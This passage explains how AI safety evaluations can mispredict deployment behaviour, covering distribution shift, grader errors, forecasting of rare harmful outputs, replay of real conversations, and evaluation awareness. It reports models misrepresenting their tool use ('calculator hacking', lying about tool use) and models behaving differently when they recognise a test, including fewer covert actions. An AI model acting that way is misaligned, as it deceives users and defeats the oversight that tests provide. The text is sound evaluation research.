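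Now suppose that 1% of real traffic is of a kind the test lacked, such as requests in a language that nobody included, and that the system fails on 20% of it. This traffic alone adds

0.01 · 20% = 0.2%

to the overall failure rate, which is twice the limit from the test. With a million requests a day, that makes 2,000 failures a day. The shift itself is tiny. If nothing else has changed, the total variation is 0.01, and even a perfect domain classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time.

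Random sampling still works. A sample of 3,000 real requests would contain about 30 of the new kind and about six failures, and the chance of seeing no failures would be only 0.25%. The sequential tests from the section on labels also work, using the failure rate instead of the error rate. But rare behaviours require large samples. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 replies takes about 80,000 graded replies, at the same power and false-alarm level as in the earlier calculations.

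### When the mix of requests changes

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured a change in the mix of requests. They took three open models whose safety training others had removed and retrained them on pairs of safe and harmful replies. They then tested the models on three collections of harmful requests and had a language model sort all the prompts into categories.

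The table shows six of the 12 categories, with results for the standard training method. The last column multiplies each category's change in share by its harmful-reply rate, as in the earlier formula for the change in error.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful replies | Effect on overall rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | +2.3 |
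| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | +1.4 |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% | +1.4 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% | +1.0 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | −0.7 |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | −3.2 |

The remaining categories add 0.2 points. The new mix raises the harmful-reply rate by only about 2.3 points, from 19.3% to 21.6%. Malware requests became more than five times as common, but the category with the highest harmful-reply rate, "other", shrank by more than half, which offset most of the increase.

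The effect also depends on the model. Kumar and colleagues' training method, which presents examples from easy to hard, reduced the malware rate to 3.8% but the rate for "other" only to 32.1%. For models trained this way, the same change in the mix lowers the overall rate by about 0.8 points.

These calculations use test-prompt rates for both mixes because the study doesn't report rates by category for training prompts. However, a malware request in the tests may be harder to handle than one in the training data. A domain classifier distinguished the training prompts from each test collection with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training data. The two mixes of categories overlap by about 75%, so the prompts probably differ in wording or format as well as subject.

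Reweighting therefore works here only for differences that someone has recorded. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that standard corrections miss the unobserved part of a shift. They derive limits on worst-case performance for an assumed strength of the unobserved variables. As with the earlier limits on how far labels can change, the user has to justify the assumption or collect target labels.

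### When a model does the grading

A grader's mistakes can hide a change or create the appearance of one. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader flags all 10 along with 100 harmless replies. Only 9% of the flagged replies are real cases. If a new model's writing style doubles the false alarms, the count rises from 110 to 210, although the behaviour is as rare as before. The new X-ray machine in the pneumonia example caused the same kind of error.

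Kumar and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4o-mini, against human judgements on 100 replies it had labelled safe and 100 it had labelled unsafe. Its labels matched the human judgements on 93% of the replies, compared with 82% to 91% for three other graders. Of its 14 errors, 13 were harmful replies labelled safe.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their harmful-reply rates are slightly too low, but the error may be larger. If 13% of the "safe" verdicts were also wrong for the models with standard training, the true harmful-reply rate would be about 32% instead of 22%. They also argue that the missed cases make their method's advantage look smaller than it is. That is true if the grader misses the same share of harmful replies for every model, but if the same share of its "safe" verdicts is wrong for every model, the advantage looks larger than it is.

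Human verdicts on a random sample from the target can correct for the grader's errors, as prediction-powered inference does for other labels made by a model. For rare behaviours, most of the work is in finding what the grader missed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged replies is harmful, people would have to read about 30,000 of them and find none harmful.

### From thousands of queries to millions

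A test can also miss a failure because it contains far fewer queries than the model will receive in use. A model's reply to the same query varies, so a query that it nearly always refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimate how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries.

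Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that −ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with ln n. This means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.01%. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecasts are

- one query in 10,000 above 0.2%
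- one query in 100,000 above 1.7%

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

The researchers generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

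Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes less work than judging complete answers. In a smaller test, the team sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any of the queries would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. In the example with 3,000 prompts, the method could estimate how often familiar requests fail at a larger scale, but not how often the missing 1% do. People who want harmful answers may also change their queries in response to the model.

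### Replaying real conversations

A developer can reduce the difference between test and use by building the test from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI:

1. Draw random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
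3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade them for known kinds, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Rates of disallowed content, such as sexual or hateful text, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's existing test, made of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, predicted the direction of seven.

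The method did less well against the simple forecast that every rate stays the same. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also weren't made entirely in advance, because the team improved the method after the release, though before looking at the outcomes.

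The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the conversations were the model's own, any remaining gap between the replayed and actual rates had to come from the replay software, for instance from tools that behaved differently than in deployment. The team measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing this replay with the replay of the previous model's conversations. Without the software problems, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shift in conversations therefore caused less error than the imperfect simulation, at least between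 two successive models with similar uses.

Replaying conversations is still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Outside researchers don't have access to a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations shared in 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the resulting rates were on average within a factor of about three of the actual rates, a surprisingly small error for conversations two to three years old. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most related to agents, such as lying about the use of tools, as for the rest.

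Agents are harder to test this way because their own actions determine what they see next. Two models that start from the same task may open different files and get different error messages. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model was given pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% after the simulator gained access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses. The second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a simulation that looks realistic can still give the wrong failure rate.

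### When the model recognises a test

A test can fail to predict behaviour in use even if its requests cover the right subjects. Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1% of requests it recognises as tests and on 1% of the others. If it recognises 99% of test requests and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, the two rates are

in the test: 0.99 · 0.1% + 0.01 · 1% = 0.11%

in use: 0.05 · 0.1% + 0.95 · 1% = 0.96%

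The test understates the problem almost ninefold. Comparing topics or average embeddings may miss the cue that the model responds to, such as an unlikely detail in the request. A more sensitive detector may find the cue but can't show that the model's behaviour depends on it.

The recognition rates in this example are realistic. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to base most of its answers on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of six open models could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7.

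It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap of more than one percentage point. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found only weak links between detecting a test, changing behaviour and being controllable, with one of 15 correlations statistically significant. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but it doesn't measure how wrong the result is.

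Some developers look for warning signs in what a model writes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real traffic by how often Beam, a language model, mentions being tested. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the cues that tell a model it is being tested. In the study by Williams and colleagues, three measures of test recognition on replayed conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. To measure how the cues affect behaviour, a developer can give a model the same requests with and without them and compare how often it misbehaves. The comparison works only if the grader makes the same mistakes in both conditions, so the grader shouldn't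 see the cues.
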